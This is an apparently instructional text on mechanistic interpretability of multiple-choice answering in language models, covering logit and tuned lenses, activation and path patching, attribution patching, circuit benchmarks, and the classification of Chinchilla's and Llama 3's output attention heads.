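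The lens shows when the answer appears, but attribution is better for seeing which component put it there, since a rise in the logit of B at layer 40 could come from any of 65 components. A lens reading can also be temporary. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for people outside the field, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at an intermediate layer. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw this when they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X. Olmo and Qwen at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only in later layers.

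Both techniques assume that the unembedding matrix is the right way to read vectors from earlier layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, calls this a critical limitation of the logit lens, because a model may organise information very differently in its middle layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a separate correction for each layer that converts the residual stream into a form the unembedding matrix can decode.

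*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the logit lens and the tuned lens at each layer of a 12-layer model by checking how often each one's top token is the correct next token. After the first layer, the logit lens is right 3% of the time and the tuned lens 9%. In the middle of the network, they are right 11% and 19% of the time, and at the last layer both reach 39%. So the plain unembedding matrix misses some of what earlier layers contain.

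The correction may matter less when the answer is one of a few fixed tokens. In an exploratory test on 100 yes-or-no prompts with single-token labels, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that switching from the logit lens to a tuned lens made little difference. The test was small, with one training run per lens, but its format is closer to multiple choice than ordinary text is.

In a ranking of components, this problem mainly shows up as a low direct score for a component that matters a great deal under patching. Olmo 7B Instruct shows the same pattern across whole layers. As the previous section described, patching identified layer 24 as important when the answer moved, but the correct letter's logit rose most at layers 26 and 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model needs a couple of layers to turn the information from layer 24 into higher scores for the letter.

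Oskin's model shows the same mismatch between individual components. Oskin estimated what components in the middle of the network pass to one another and compared the estimates with what the receiving components read. Estimates based on the unembedding matrix missed the connection, with a correlation of −0.02, while those based on the average vectors that the receiving layer actually gets for each token had a correlation of 0.28.

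A low direct score can still be correct, but it is not evidence that a component is unimportant. Lieberum and colleagues knew about the tuned lens research, but judged that reading contributions through the unembedding matrix was still largely sound and made no correction.

### Why the ranking uses logits and not probabilities

Probabilities are easier to interpret than logits, but a researcher cannot divide them among components in the same way. Suppose the four labels start with equal logits, so that B has a probability of 25% among them, and two heads each add 2 to the logit of B. The first raises its probability from 25% to 71%, and the second from 71% to 95%. The heads contribute equally to the logit, but the first gets credit for 46 percentage points and the second for 24, and swapping their order swaps the credit. *TPA* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, runs into this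 problem when dividing a change in probability among the heads of a layer, so it switches to logits for that step.

Logits also make it easier to see when a component works against a particular label. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a label can have a probability close to zero whether its logit is average or below average, so a component that lowers the logit from average to below average barely changes the label's probability.

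Probabilities are still useful for interpreting changes in the logits. They show whether a label is more likely than the rest of the vocabulary, and they allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales. In Olmo 7B Instruct, the last layer raises the logits of all tokens, so the correct letter's logit jumps sharply there but its probability does not change.

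## Checking the ranked components by patching

The ranking does not show how much the answer depends on the top components. Activation patching tests this by replacing a component's output during a run and measuring how the logits change.

### Carrying one output across

Lieberum and colleagues tested each of the 45 output nodes in these steps:

1. Sample two MMLU prompts with different correct letters, an original prompt and a source prompt.
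2. Run the model on the source prompt and store the node's output at the final position.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace the node's output with the stored one. All later components recompute their outputs from the changed residual stream.
4. Measure the change in the logit of the letter that is correct in the source prompt, and subtract the mean change over the four labels.
5. Average the result over many pairs of prompts.

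Write $z_k$ for the logit of label $k$ in the normal run on the original prompt, $z'_k$ for its logit in the patched run, and $s$ for the letter that is correct in the source prompt. Then

$$\text{total effect} = (z'_s - z_s) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} (z'_k - z_k)$$

For example, say the original question asks which planet is closest to the Sun (answer B) and the source question asks which planet is largest (answer D). If the patch raises D's logit by 0.6, lowers B's by 0.6 and leaves the other two unchanged, the total effect is 0.6. The model may still answer B, because the total effect can be positive even when the shift is too small to change the answer.

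This number is on a slightly different scale from the net effect used for the ranking, because a net effect describes one prompt, whereas a patch swaps one output for another. For example, a head with a net effect of 0.9 on the correct label averages −0.3 on each wrong label, since its net effects on the four labels sum to zero. D is wrong in the original prompt, so the head contributes about −0.3 to D before the patch and 0.9 after it. If no later component responded, the total effect would be 1.2, a third more than the net effect. If the two numbers are equal, later components have probably cancelled part of the patch.

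Patching also exposes false positives like the head that Janiak and colleagues found. Its output hardly depended on the prompt, so its total effect would be close to zero.

### Denoising and noising

Denoising patches an output from a run with the right answer into a corrupted run, and noising does the reverse. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes denoising as a test of whether an output is sufficient to recover the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary.

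The two can disagree when components depend on each other. Imagine that heads G and H both send information to a later head:

| What the later head needs | Denoising G alone | Noising G alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both G and H | Restores nothing, so misses G | Destroys the answer, so finds G |
| Either G or H | Restores the answer, so finds G | Changes nothing, so misses G |

Denoising can therefore miss a component that works only in combination with others, and noising can miss one that has a substitute.

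In the Chinchilla experiments, the "corrupted" prompt is a valid question with a different answer, so one patched run can test for both denoising and noising effects. A rise in the score of the source prompt's letter shows that the node's output helps produce the new answer (denoising), and a fall in the score of the original prompt's letter shows that the old answer depended on the output that the patch removed (noising). Lieberum and colleagues scored the source prompt's letter, so their results show denoising effects. Wiegreffe and colleagues plot the scores of all four labels after each patch, which shows both changes.

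### One node at a time

In Chinchilla, total effects followed direct effects only loosely. The two nodes with the largest direct effects, L40 H62 followed by one other, had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this. They suggested that later parts of the model may weaken logits that are too strong, as a kind of confidence calibration, but did not investigate it. They also noted that the difference could be an artefact of mixing activations from two different prompts or of fixing the RMS in the direct-effect calculation.

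L24 H18 had a small direct effect but one of the largest total effects. It acts mainly through other output heads, which use its information to find the correct label.

Each node's total effect varied widely across 1,024 prompts. L30 H26, for example, had a median total effect of zero but a considerable effect on some prompts. An average near zero could therefore mean that a node never matters, or that it helps on some questions and hurts on others.

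When B was the correct answer, almost all the nodes had a negative total effect. Taking a node's output from a run where B was correct and inserting it into another run usually made B less likely relative to the other labels. Lieberum and colleagues could not explain this, and describe the results by letter as confusing and at odds with their other findings. They suspect that backup behaviour, in which other components take over when one changes, distorted the single-node results.

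Another possible cause is that inserting any output from another prompt might disturb the model and lower B's logit. Every node would then seem to lower B's logit, whatever information it carried. One could check this by patching between two prompts whose answer is A. If B's logit still falls, the disturbance is responsible, since neither prompt favours B.

Because of these results, Lieberum and colleagues kept all 45 nodes instead of filtering them by total effect. The spread within each node made it hard to choose a cut-off, and the B results made the averages hard to trust. Requiring a positive total effect for every letter would have removed nearly the whole list. The 45 are therefore the nodes with the highest direct effects, and patching has not confirmed each one individually.

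### All 45 nodes at once

Patching the whole set gave a much clearer result. Lieberum and colleagues took the outputs of all 45 nodes from the source run and put them into the original run together, using 128 prompts for each correct letter. They compared three conditions:

| Condition | Prompt the model reads | Answer used for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Normal performance | Source | Source |
| Unrelated answer | Source | Original |
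| Patched | Original, with 45 outputs from the source run | Source |

The patched runs recovered most of the model's performance, both in accuracy among the four letters and in loss. The loss used probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so a patched run could have a low loss only if the model also kept most of its probability on the letters.

Some patches are certain to restore the answer. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer must transfer the answer, because the model computes its prediction from there. The result here is informative because patching 45 of the 5,200 outputs comes close to the same effect.

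One reason the joint result is so much cleaner may be that the nodes no longer counteract each other. When a researcher patches a single node, the other 44 still write the original letter, and some may change their output in response. Patching all 45 from the source run makes them all write the new letter, and none can change its output in response.

The experiment does not show that the 45 nodes are the whole circuit, because their outputs came from a complete run on the source prompt, in which earlier components had already processed the question and determined the option. Lieberum and colleagues explain that denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, because patching a set of nodes that all the relevant information passes through restores the answer even though the set leaves out everything upstream.

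The experiment also doesn't prove that the nodes work only through their direct effects. Lieberum and colleagues write that the 45 nodes recover almost all the performance "through direct effects", but they measured the set's total effect. The patched outputs also reach thousands of other components, which recompute and may add to the answer. L24 H18, one of the 45, is known to work mainly through other heads. Changing only the direct connections from the 45 nodes to the logits would show how much of the recovery is direct.

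### When later components push back

Suppose a patch makes a head add 1.0 to the logit of B, and a later head reads the stronger signal and lowers that logit by 0.6. The direct effect is +1.0 and the total effect is +0.4.

The same total of 0.4 can come from two quite different mechanisms. Here is what happens in each case when a researcher removes the first head:

| Mechanism | B's logit in the normal run | B's logit without the first head | Fall |
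|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.4 |
| Backup | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.4 |

With suppression, the later head subtracts 0.6 from B in every normal run, so the first head adds only 0.4 on balance. With backup, the later head contributes nothing in a normal run and acts only when the first head is patched, so the first head normally supplies the full 1.0. The total effect is the same in both cases, but the later head's direct contribution in a normal run distinguishes them.

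Researchers had already seen both mechanisms in small models. In 2022, Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads in GPT-2 small that usually supplied the name and found that backup heads took over. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues called this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect. Kramár and colleagues cite that work as a reason why patching often disagrees substantially with direct effects, because patching gives a component less weight when later components would compensate for the change.

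Also in 2023, McDougall and colleagues described copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a token that earlier components predict and that appears earlier in the text. The correct label in a multiple-choice prompt meets both conditions, since the output nodes predict it and it appears in the list of options. Copy suppression could therefore explain why Chinchilla's top two nodes have such small total effects, but no experiment on Chinchilla has tested this.

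Later measurements suggest that heavy cancellation happens but is not typical. Kramár and colleagues divided individual neurons' direct effect by their total effect in Pythia 12B, an open model, on a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. But two of the neurons that their fast approximation had missed most badly had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, so later components had cancelled most of what they wrote. The cancellation also depended on the pair of prompts, and averaging over many pairs made it less of a problem.

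The amount of compensation may also depend on the model's design. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares six models on three types of circuit. In models with multi-head attention, where every head has its own keys and values, the circuits were spread out and hard to disrupt by removing particular heads. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and removing those heads clearly disrupted them. Chinchilla uses multi-head attention and Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, so if the finding extends to multiple choice, patching single heads should give clearer results in Llama 3 than it did in Chinchilla.

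*How LLMs Are Persuaded* offers some support for this. It studies four-option questions that a model answers correctly until a misleading passage changes its answer. For every head and MLP, the researchers ran the model on the misleading prompt, patched in that component's output from a clean run, and measured how much probability the correct option regained. Most components restored almost none, but a few attention heads in the middle layers restored a lot. The strongest in Llama 3 was L17 H24. The paper names the Hydra effect and copy suppression as risks of this kind of patching, but neither prevented a clear result here. The four model families included Olmo 2 as well as Llama 3, so the pattern may not be due to grouped-query attention alone.

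### Patching one connection

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a node, so it cannot show which route an effect took. Path patching changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest of the model alone. To test the connection from node A to a later node B, a researcher does the following:

1. Run both prompts and store A's output on each.
2. In B's input on the original prompt, before normalisation, swap A's original output for its output from the source prompt:

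$$x_B' = x_B - A(\text{original}) + A(\text{source})$$

3. Recompute B from this new input. The components between A and B keep their original outputs, so no effect can reach B through them.
4. Measure the change in B, or pass B's new output on and measure the change in the logits.

In the two-head example, patching only the connection from the first head to the logits gives +1.0. Patching only its connection to the second head, and letting the second head's new output reach the logits, gives −0.6. Path patching separates these two effects, which ordinary patching combines into a single +0.4. In a real network, the separate effects may not add up exactly to the combined effect, because softmax and normalisation are not linear.

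Patching can also measure effects on attention instead of logits. To find which nodes influence where certain output heads attend, Lieberum and colleagues patched the connection from each earlier node to one of these heads, changing only the input from which the head computes its query at the final position. They then recorded how much attention the head paid to the correct and incorrect labels. L24 H18 had the largest and most consistent influence, which explains why its total effect is large even though its direct effect is small.

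A node can also affect a head's queries, keys or values separately, so path patching has several possible connections to test between a node and a later head. Even without that distinction, Chinchilla has more than 13 million pairs of heads and MLPs in different layers. Testing every connection is therefore infeasible, and researchers usually start from a few nodes of interest and work backwards.

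### What patching costs

Direct attribution needs one forward pass per prompt, but patching needs a separate run for every node on every pair of prompts. With 128 pairs, testing the 45 output nodes takes 5,760 patched runs, and testing all 5,200 heads and MLPs at the final position would take 665,600. Testing smaller units, such as neurons, would take far more. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per position.

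Attribution patching (AtP), which Nanda proposed in 2022, avoids most of these runs by estimating the effect of a patch from a gradient. The gradient gives the rate at which the measured quantity $\mathcal{L}$ changes when a node's output $n$ changes slightly. Multiplying it by the actual difference between the two outputs gives an estimate of the effect:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n_{\text{source}} - n_{\text{original}}\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{original}}$$

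Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node at once. Unlike direct attribution, the estimate includes indirect effects and works at every position in the prompt, so it can find nodes such as those at the option contents, whose direct effect on the answer is zero by definition.

The estimate assumes that the model responds linearly, and Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which this makes important nodes look unimportant. One is saturated attention. If a head splits its attention between two positions and the first has a score 8 higher, the first position gets 99.97% of the attention, and small changes in the score barely affect that share. If a patch to the query then lowers the score difference by 12, the gradient estimate is that attention to the first position will fall by 0.4 percentage points, but it actually falls by 98. Heads that attend almost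 entirely to one label are vulnerable to this error.

The other situation is cancellation between a node's direct and indirect effects. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by only 5%, it gives −0.9975, and the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

The improved method, AtP\*, corrects each problem. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. A node whose direct and indirect effects cancel will get a larger estimate when the method blocks the layer responsible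 for the indirect effect.

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to decide which nodes to patch first. Ordinary patching of the top candidates then exposes any false positives. Missed nodes are harder to find, so they also patch random subsets of the remaining nodes to put a statistical upper limit on how large a missed effect could be. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, AtP found the most important nodes with much less compute than the other methods they tried, and AtP\* did better still.

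These tests covered neurons and the parts of attention heads. The researchers are less confident about larger units such as whole layers, because a bigger change is less likely to have a linear effect. This matters because 13 of the 45 output nodes are whole MLP layers. But Chinchilla has only 80 MLPs, so one can patch each of them exactly at the final position and use the approximation only for the 5,120 heads.

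### How well automated methods find multiple-choice circuits

The *MIB* benchmark tests whether such shortcuts find the right components. Mueller and colleagues use each method to score a model's connections (edges), then build circuits of increasing size from the best-scoring ones. To test a circuit, they keep the original prompt's values on its edges and use values from a second prompt on all other edges. This is stricter than the joint test in Chinchilla, where everything outside the 45 nodes could change in response.

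They measure the result by faithfulness. Let $m$ be the logit of the original prompt's correct answer minus the logit of the second prompt's correct answer. For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every edge replaced. If $m$ is 6 in the full model, −4 with everything replaced and 3.5 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 7.5/10, or 0.75. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does.

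Faithfulness depends on the size of the circuit, so they measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. A circuit scores well on CPR if it contains the components that help with the task, but to score well on CMD it must reproduce the model's behaviour, including the effect of components that suppress the answer.

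These are some of the scores on the multiple-choice colour questions:

| Method | CMD: Qwen 0.5B | CMD: Gemma 2B | CMD: Llama 8B | CPR: Qwen 0.5B | CPR: Gemma 2B | CPR: Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.36 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
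| Attribution patching of edges | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| The same with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 1.16 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Attribution patching of neurons with integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.71 | 1.87 |

Integrated gradients average the slope at several points between the two prompts instead of using the slope at one end. In the saturated-head example, some of those points would fall where attention is switching between the two positions, so the estimate would reflect the change. The version of this method that scores edges performed best on average across the benchmark's tasks.

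Exact patching did worse on Qwen than its approximation, attribution patching, with a CMD of 0.36 against 0.07. It was so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. They also note that exact patching measures each edge on its own, which may not predict the effect of replacing many edges together. The Chinchilla results show a similar mismatch between confusing single-node effects and a clear joint effect. However, attribution patching also scores edges one at a time, so this cannot be the only reason it did better.

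The neuron-based method has the highest CPR on Gemma and Llama but a poor CMD. A high CPR can occur with a poor CMD because a CPR above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Circuits built for CPR take the components with the highest positive scores and can leave out those that work against the right answer. The list of output nodes in Chinchilla has the same bias. Such a set can recover the right answer well without accurately representing how the model balances the evidence for and against it.

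Small differences in the table mean little, because the test set has only 50 questions. On a second, private set of 50, the CMD of edge attribution patching on Qwen was 0.12 instead of 0.07. This kind of noise is too small to explain the gap between the edge attribution methods and random circuits.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new methods that three teams entered in a public competition to improve on these scores. Averaging the scores of four existing methods gave a CMD of 0.04 and a CPR of 1.19 for Qwen on the colour questions, slightly better than the best earlier results of 0.05 and 1.17. Another team noticed that the same edge could get a positive score on some samples and a negative one on others, much like the nodes with widely spread effects in Chinchilla, so they resampled the training data and dropped edges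 whose sign was unstable. Combined with a better way of selecting edges, this worked well on several tasks, but for Llama on the colour questions the CMD was 0.45, far worse than with plain attribution patching.

The benchmark scores how well a method finds a circuit from the prompt to the answer, and the output nodes are only the last part of that circuit. A good score also does not show what any component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes that methods increasingly automate the search for components, but explaining them still largely requires human analysis. The analysis of Chinchilla's output heads began with where each head attends.

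## Sorting the attention heads by where they look

All 32 of Chinchilla's output heads raise the correct letter's logit, but they don't all get their information from the same part of the prompt. One may copy the letter from the correct label, while another strengthens a signal that has already reached the final position. Measuring direct effects can't distinguish these cases, so Lieberum and colleagues sorted the heads by where each one attends from the final position.

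### Why raw attention misleads

A head's attention weights sum to one, so the head has to attend somewhere even when it has no useful output to add. In that case, it can give most of its attention to a token whose value vector is close to zero. A plot of the raw weights shows strong attention to that token, even though it contributes almost nothing.

Value-weighted attention corrects for this by multiplying the attention probability at each position $j$ by the length of the value vector there:

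$$\text{value-weighted attention}_j = a_j \,\lVert v_j \rVert$$

Suppose a head attends to only two positions:

| Position | Attention | Length of value vector | Value-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prelude | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Label B | 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 |

The prelude token gets nine times as much attention as label B, but the vector it adds to the head's weighted sum is less than half as long as label B's. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a similar example and reports that in GPT-2, tokens that get little attention can have much longer value vectors.

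Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the opposite in BERT, an early transformer. BERT's heads often attend strongly to a separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet other researchers had found that changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 sequences from Wikipedia and measured the length of the vector each token contributed. The separator contributed little because its vectors tended to be shorter where its attention weight was higher (a rank correlation of −0.69). Ordinary words showed almost no such relationship (−0.06). This supports the idea that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing.

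The same problem affects the search for inactive heads in newer models. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares ways to detect these heads in three families of language models. Measures based on the average length of a head's output found inactive heads that measures based only on attention weights missed. On average, more than 12% of heads were inactive, and removing them in specific contexts kept MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original.

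Value-weighted attention has limits too. Lieberum and colleagues measure the value vector before the output matrix $W_O$ transforms it, while Kobayashi and colleagues measure it afterwards. The two measures can disagree if $W_O$ shrinks some directions more than others. Neither measure accounts for direction, so a long vector may have no effect on the label logits, and vectors from two positions may cancel.

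The Chinchilla plots show each head's average value-weighted attention to the prelude, the labels and the final tokens, but give only the largest value among all other positions. If that largest value is high, the head attends to the question or the option contents, but the plots don't show which. A head that spread its attention over a long option would get a low value, so a reader could overlook it.

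### The four categories in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues found four groups in these plots. They chose the categories that seemed most sensible to them and did not set numerical thresholds.

| Category | Where the head attends from the final position | Proposed function | Support for the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | The correct label | Copies that letter to the output | Experiments on the heads' attention |
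| Uniform | All the labels, roughly equally | None | None |
| Single letter | Mostly one fixed label | Perhaps part of a joint computation | Speculation |
| Amplification | The last few tokens | Strengthens information already there | Inferred from depth and attention |

L40 H62, the head with the largest direct effect, is a correct letter head. The researchers tested the function of only this category in detail. When they replaced these heads' attention with attention from a prompt with a different answer, the model's output shifted towards that answer.

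A uniform head could help by paying slightly more attention to the correct label. If it paid exactly equal attention to all four labels and each label's value vector raised its own letter by the same amount, the net effect would be zero. But suppose full attention to a label would add 10 to its letter's logit, and the head gives 28% of its attention to the correct label and 24% to each of the others. It then adds 2.8 to the correct letter and 2.4 to each wrong one, for a net effect of 0.3. On a plot, this head would still look uniform. Alternatively, the attention could be equal while the value vectors at the labels vary with the answer. No experiment on Chinchilla distinguishes these explanations.

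Amplification heads occur late in the network and attend to the end of the prompt, where earlier heads have already written information about the answer. Lieberum and colleagues therefore suggest that these heads gather this information from the last few tokens and strengthen it at the final position. For example, if the residual stream there already favours B, a head could read it and write back a vector that strengthens that preference. The researchers believe that part of the correct letter heads' effect passes through amplification heads, but they did not test this.

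L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56, which influence where the correct letter heads attend, show a similar pattern. These three heads attend mostly to the last two tokens and may be cleaning up a signal from earlier heads. If so, amplification could help the model find the correct label as well as increase that label's logit afterwards.

The paper puts the heads that fit none of the four categories in a miscellaneous group. L24 H18 and L28 H23 are the only heads on the list with a meaningful contribution from outside the prelude, labels and final tokens. The paper classes both as content gatherers, although of the two, only L24 H18 was among the six heads that most strongly influenced the correct letter heads' attention.

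### What a label can contain

The attention patterns also help show how the model connects an option with its letter. One plausible method would work like an induction head, which continues repeated text by finding an earlier match and copying what followed it. In the astronomy question, the model could first copy the letter B forward to the tokens of "Mercury". A head at the final position could then find "Mercury" and read B from those tokens.

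Lieberum and colleagues argue that Chinchilla does not do this, because its output heads attend to the labels and not to the contents. Because of the causal mask, label B holds no information about Mercury, so a head cannot identify Mercury as the right answer by reading that label. The model has probably already selected the option, and the head only retrieves its label. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that models first select an option by its content and then bind it to a symbol.

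The two content gatherers also raise the correct letter's logit directly, which complicates the argument. If this effect comes from the option contents, those positions must already contain some information about the letters, as in the induction-like method. This would be a minor route, since L24 H18 has only a small direct effect, but the attention patterns alone do not rule it out.

There is also an exception to the argument itself, because a label can contain information about earlier options. By the time the model reaches label C, it has processed Venus and Mercury and may already have recognised Mercury as correct. The paper describes how a head could use this to find the answer from the keys at the labels:

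1. If the correct option has already appeared, give the label no attention.
2. Otherwise, give the label an attention score proportional to the number of wrong options before it.

If each wrong option adds 3 to the score, the softmax gives these weights:

| Correct answer | Attention to A | Attention to B | Attention to C | Attention to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
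| C | 0% | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 5% | 95% |

The head would attend to the correct label every time with the same query, even if no information about the answer had reached the final position. The OV circuit would then only have to copy the letter.

This method requires the question to come before the options and the model to judge each option before seeing the later ones. It would do badly on a question that asks for the best of several acceptable answers, because an early option might look correct until a better one appears.

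Lieberum and colleagues think that L30 H45, one of the miscellaneous heads, plausibly uses some variant of this method, based on its attention pattern, but they did not test this. A test could combine the head's keys from a prompt where D is correct with its query from a prompt where B is correct. If the head attends to D, the keys determine the answer, and if it attends to B, the query does. In the correct letter heads, the keys alone do not identify the answer, so the exception does not seem to apply to them.

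### Single letter heads and joint computation

A head that always attends to label B cannot solve the task alone, because the information at that position can show at most whether A was correct. If A was wrong, B, C and D all remain possible. The other three options come before label D, so its residual stream could in principle contain the full answer, with D correct if A, B and C are all wrong. But most of Chinchilla's single letter heads do not seem to behave differently depending on which answer is correct.

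This makes their place on the list of output nodes puzzling, since a constant output should have an average effect of about zero. Either the sample of 128 prompts had an uneven mix of correct letters, or something about these heads varies with the answer. The variation could be in the value vectors, since the attention plots show only their length, or in small changes in attention.

Some heads may also look like single letter heads only on average. Nanda mentions a head that attends to B if B is correct. It responds to the answer, but only for one letter, so it falls between the correct letter and single letter categories. Four such heads, one for each letter, could together function as one correct letter head.

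Other models may have similar specialists, since Wiegreffe and colleagues report that a few heads specialise in promoting specific answer symbols. Their finding is about what the heads write, so a head that always attends to B and one that attends to B only when B is correct could both count as specialists in B.

Single letter heads could also solve the task together through attention head superposition, in which a model spreads several computations over the same group of heads, so that no head carries out any of them alone. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan describe this in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of preliminary notes from Anthropic's interpretability team. They trained small one-layer transformers on sequences that contained certain patterns more often than chance. In each pattern, an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one.

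The chosen patterns conflict within a single head. Suppose the earlier token is always T, and the next token should be P after X, Q after Y and R after Z. A head that attends to T from X, Y and Z copies the same value vector each time, because its OV circuit doesn't receive the token it attends from. The head can change only how much of that vector it writes, so it can't write P after X and Q after Y.

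Two heads together can handle all three patterns. In this invented example, full attention from head 1 adds 2 to P and 1.5 to R, while full attention from head 2 adds 2 to Q and 1.5 to R. Any remaining attention goes to a token whose value vector is zero.

| Current token | Head 1's attention to T | Head 2's attention to T | Logit of P | Logit of Q | Logit of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | **2** | 0 | 1.5 |
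| Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | **1.5** |

The right token has the highest logit for all three patterns, even though there are only two heads. Someone who studied head 1 alone might conclude that it only predicts P, missing that it also supplies half of the signal for R. In the trained toy models, whenever there were more conflicting patterns than heads, each pattern was spread over at least two heads. Anthropic's researchers take this as a reason for caution when studying one head in isolation.

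The comparison with Chinchilla is loose. Multiple-choice prompts always end with the same bracket, so the identity of the last token can't be the varying signal. The signal would have to be the information that earlier heads brought to the final position. Lieberum and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible explanation for the single letter heads and leave it for future work. In 2025, Anthropic's team still listed the extent of superposition across the heads of a layer as an open question on its Transformer Circuits Thread.

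### Measuring the categories with token tags

Sorting heads by eye is hard to repeat on another model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, makes the comparison more systematic in three Llama 3 models. It pairs each model with a set of questions: the 70B instruction-tuned model with school science questions, a 3B instruction-tuned model with vocabulary definitions, and a 3B base model with questions that only ask which option is a given word. The procedure is as follows:

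1. Tag every token in the prompt. Within each option, the label, the content and the line break have their own tags, as do the three tokens just before the line break and the rest of the content before them. A second set of tags records whether the option is correct. There are also tags for the question, for each token of the opening sentence and for each token of "Answer: (".
2. Rank the heads by direct effect on the correct letter and keep the top ones that together account for at least 80%.
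3. For each of these heads, average the value-weighted attention to the tokens with each tag, using prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Classify the heads by the tags that receive the most.

A token can have several tags, which makes it possible to separate heads that would otherwise look the same. These four invented heads have value vectors of length 1, and each letter is correct equally often:

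| Head | Label A | Label B | Label C | Label D | Correct label | Each incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to the correct label | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Attends equally to all labels | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Always attends to B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Attends to B only if B is correct | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

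The first two heads would be indistinguishable with only the four letter tags. The tags for correct and incorrect labels separate those two heads, and also separate a head that always attends to B from one like Nanda's example.

Four of the classes in Llama 3 correspond to those in Chinchilla. Correct-label heads match the correct letter heads, single answer heads match the single letter heads, and constant heads match the uniform heads. Late heads attend mainly to the last few tokens, like the amplification heads, although "late" is a more cautious name because it doesn't imply that they amplify anything. Some of these types recurred across model sizes, question sets and prompt formats, including prompts that put the options before the question.

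The fifth class, correct-newline heads, attends to the line break after the correct option. Because this line break comes after both the label and the content, causal masking allows it to hold information about both. In the astronomy question, the line break after "Mercury" can contain both the letter B and the fact that Mercury is the right answer. A head that reads it could get the choice and the letter from the same place, which a head that reads label B cannot do. So the claim that output heads only fetch a name for an option already chosen may not apply to these Llama heads. Their attention alone does not show whether they copy the letter or pass on the content, as Chinchilla's content gatherers do.

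The tags make the measurements repeatable, but the boundaries between head types are still a matter of judgement. For example, the post defines a correct-newline head as one that gives "significant attention" to the correct option's line break, but it gives no numerical cut-off. Its results also cover only Llama 3.

### Checking a claimed category

Lieberum and colleagues say that the boundaries between their groups are not sharp and encourage readers to look at the full set of plots. Anyone with access to a model's activations can go further simply by plotting prompts with each correct letter separately, since averaging over all prompts can make a correct letter head look uniform.

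A second check is to find which position the head's direct effect comes from. The head's output is a sum over positions, so its contribution to the label logits can be divided exactly:

$$\Delta^{(j)} = \frac{a_j}{\mathrm{RMS}}\, W_U^{ABCD}\, W_O\, v_j$$

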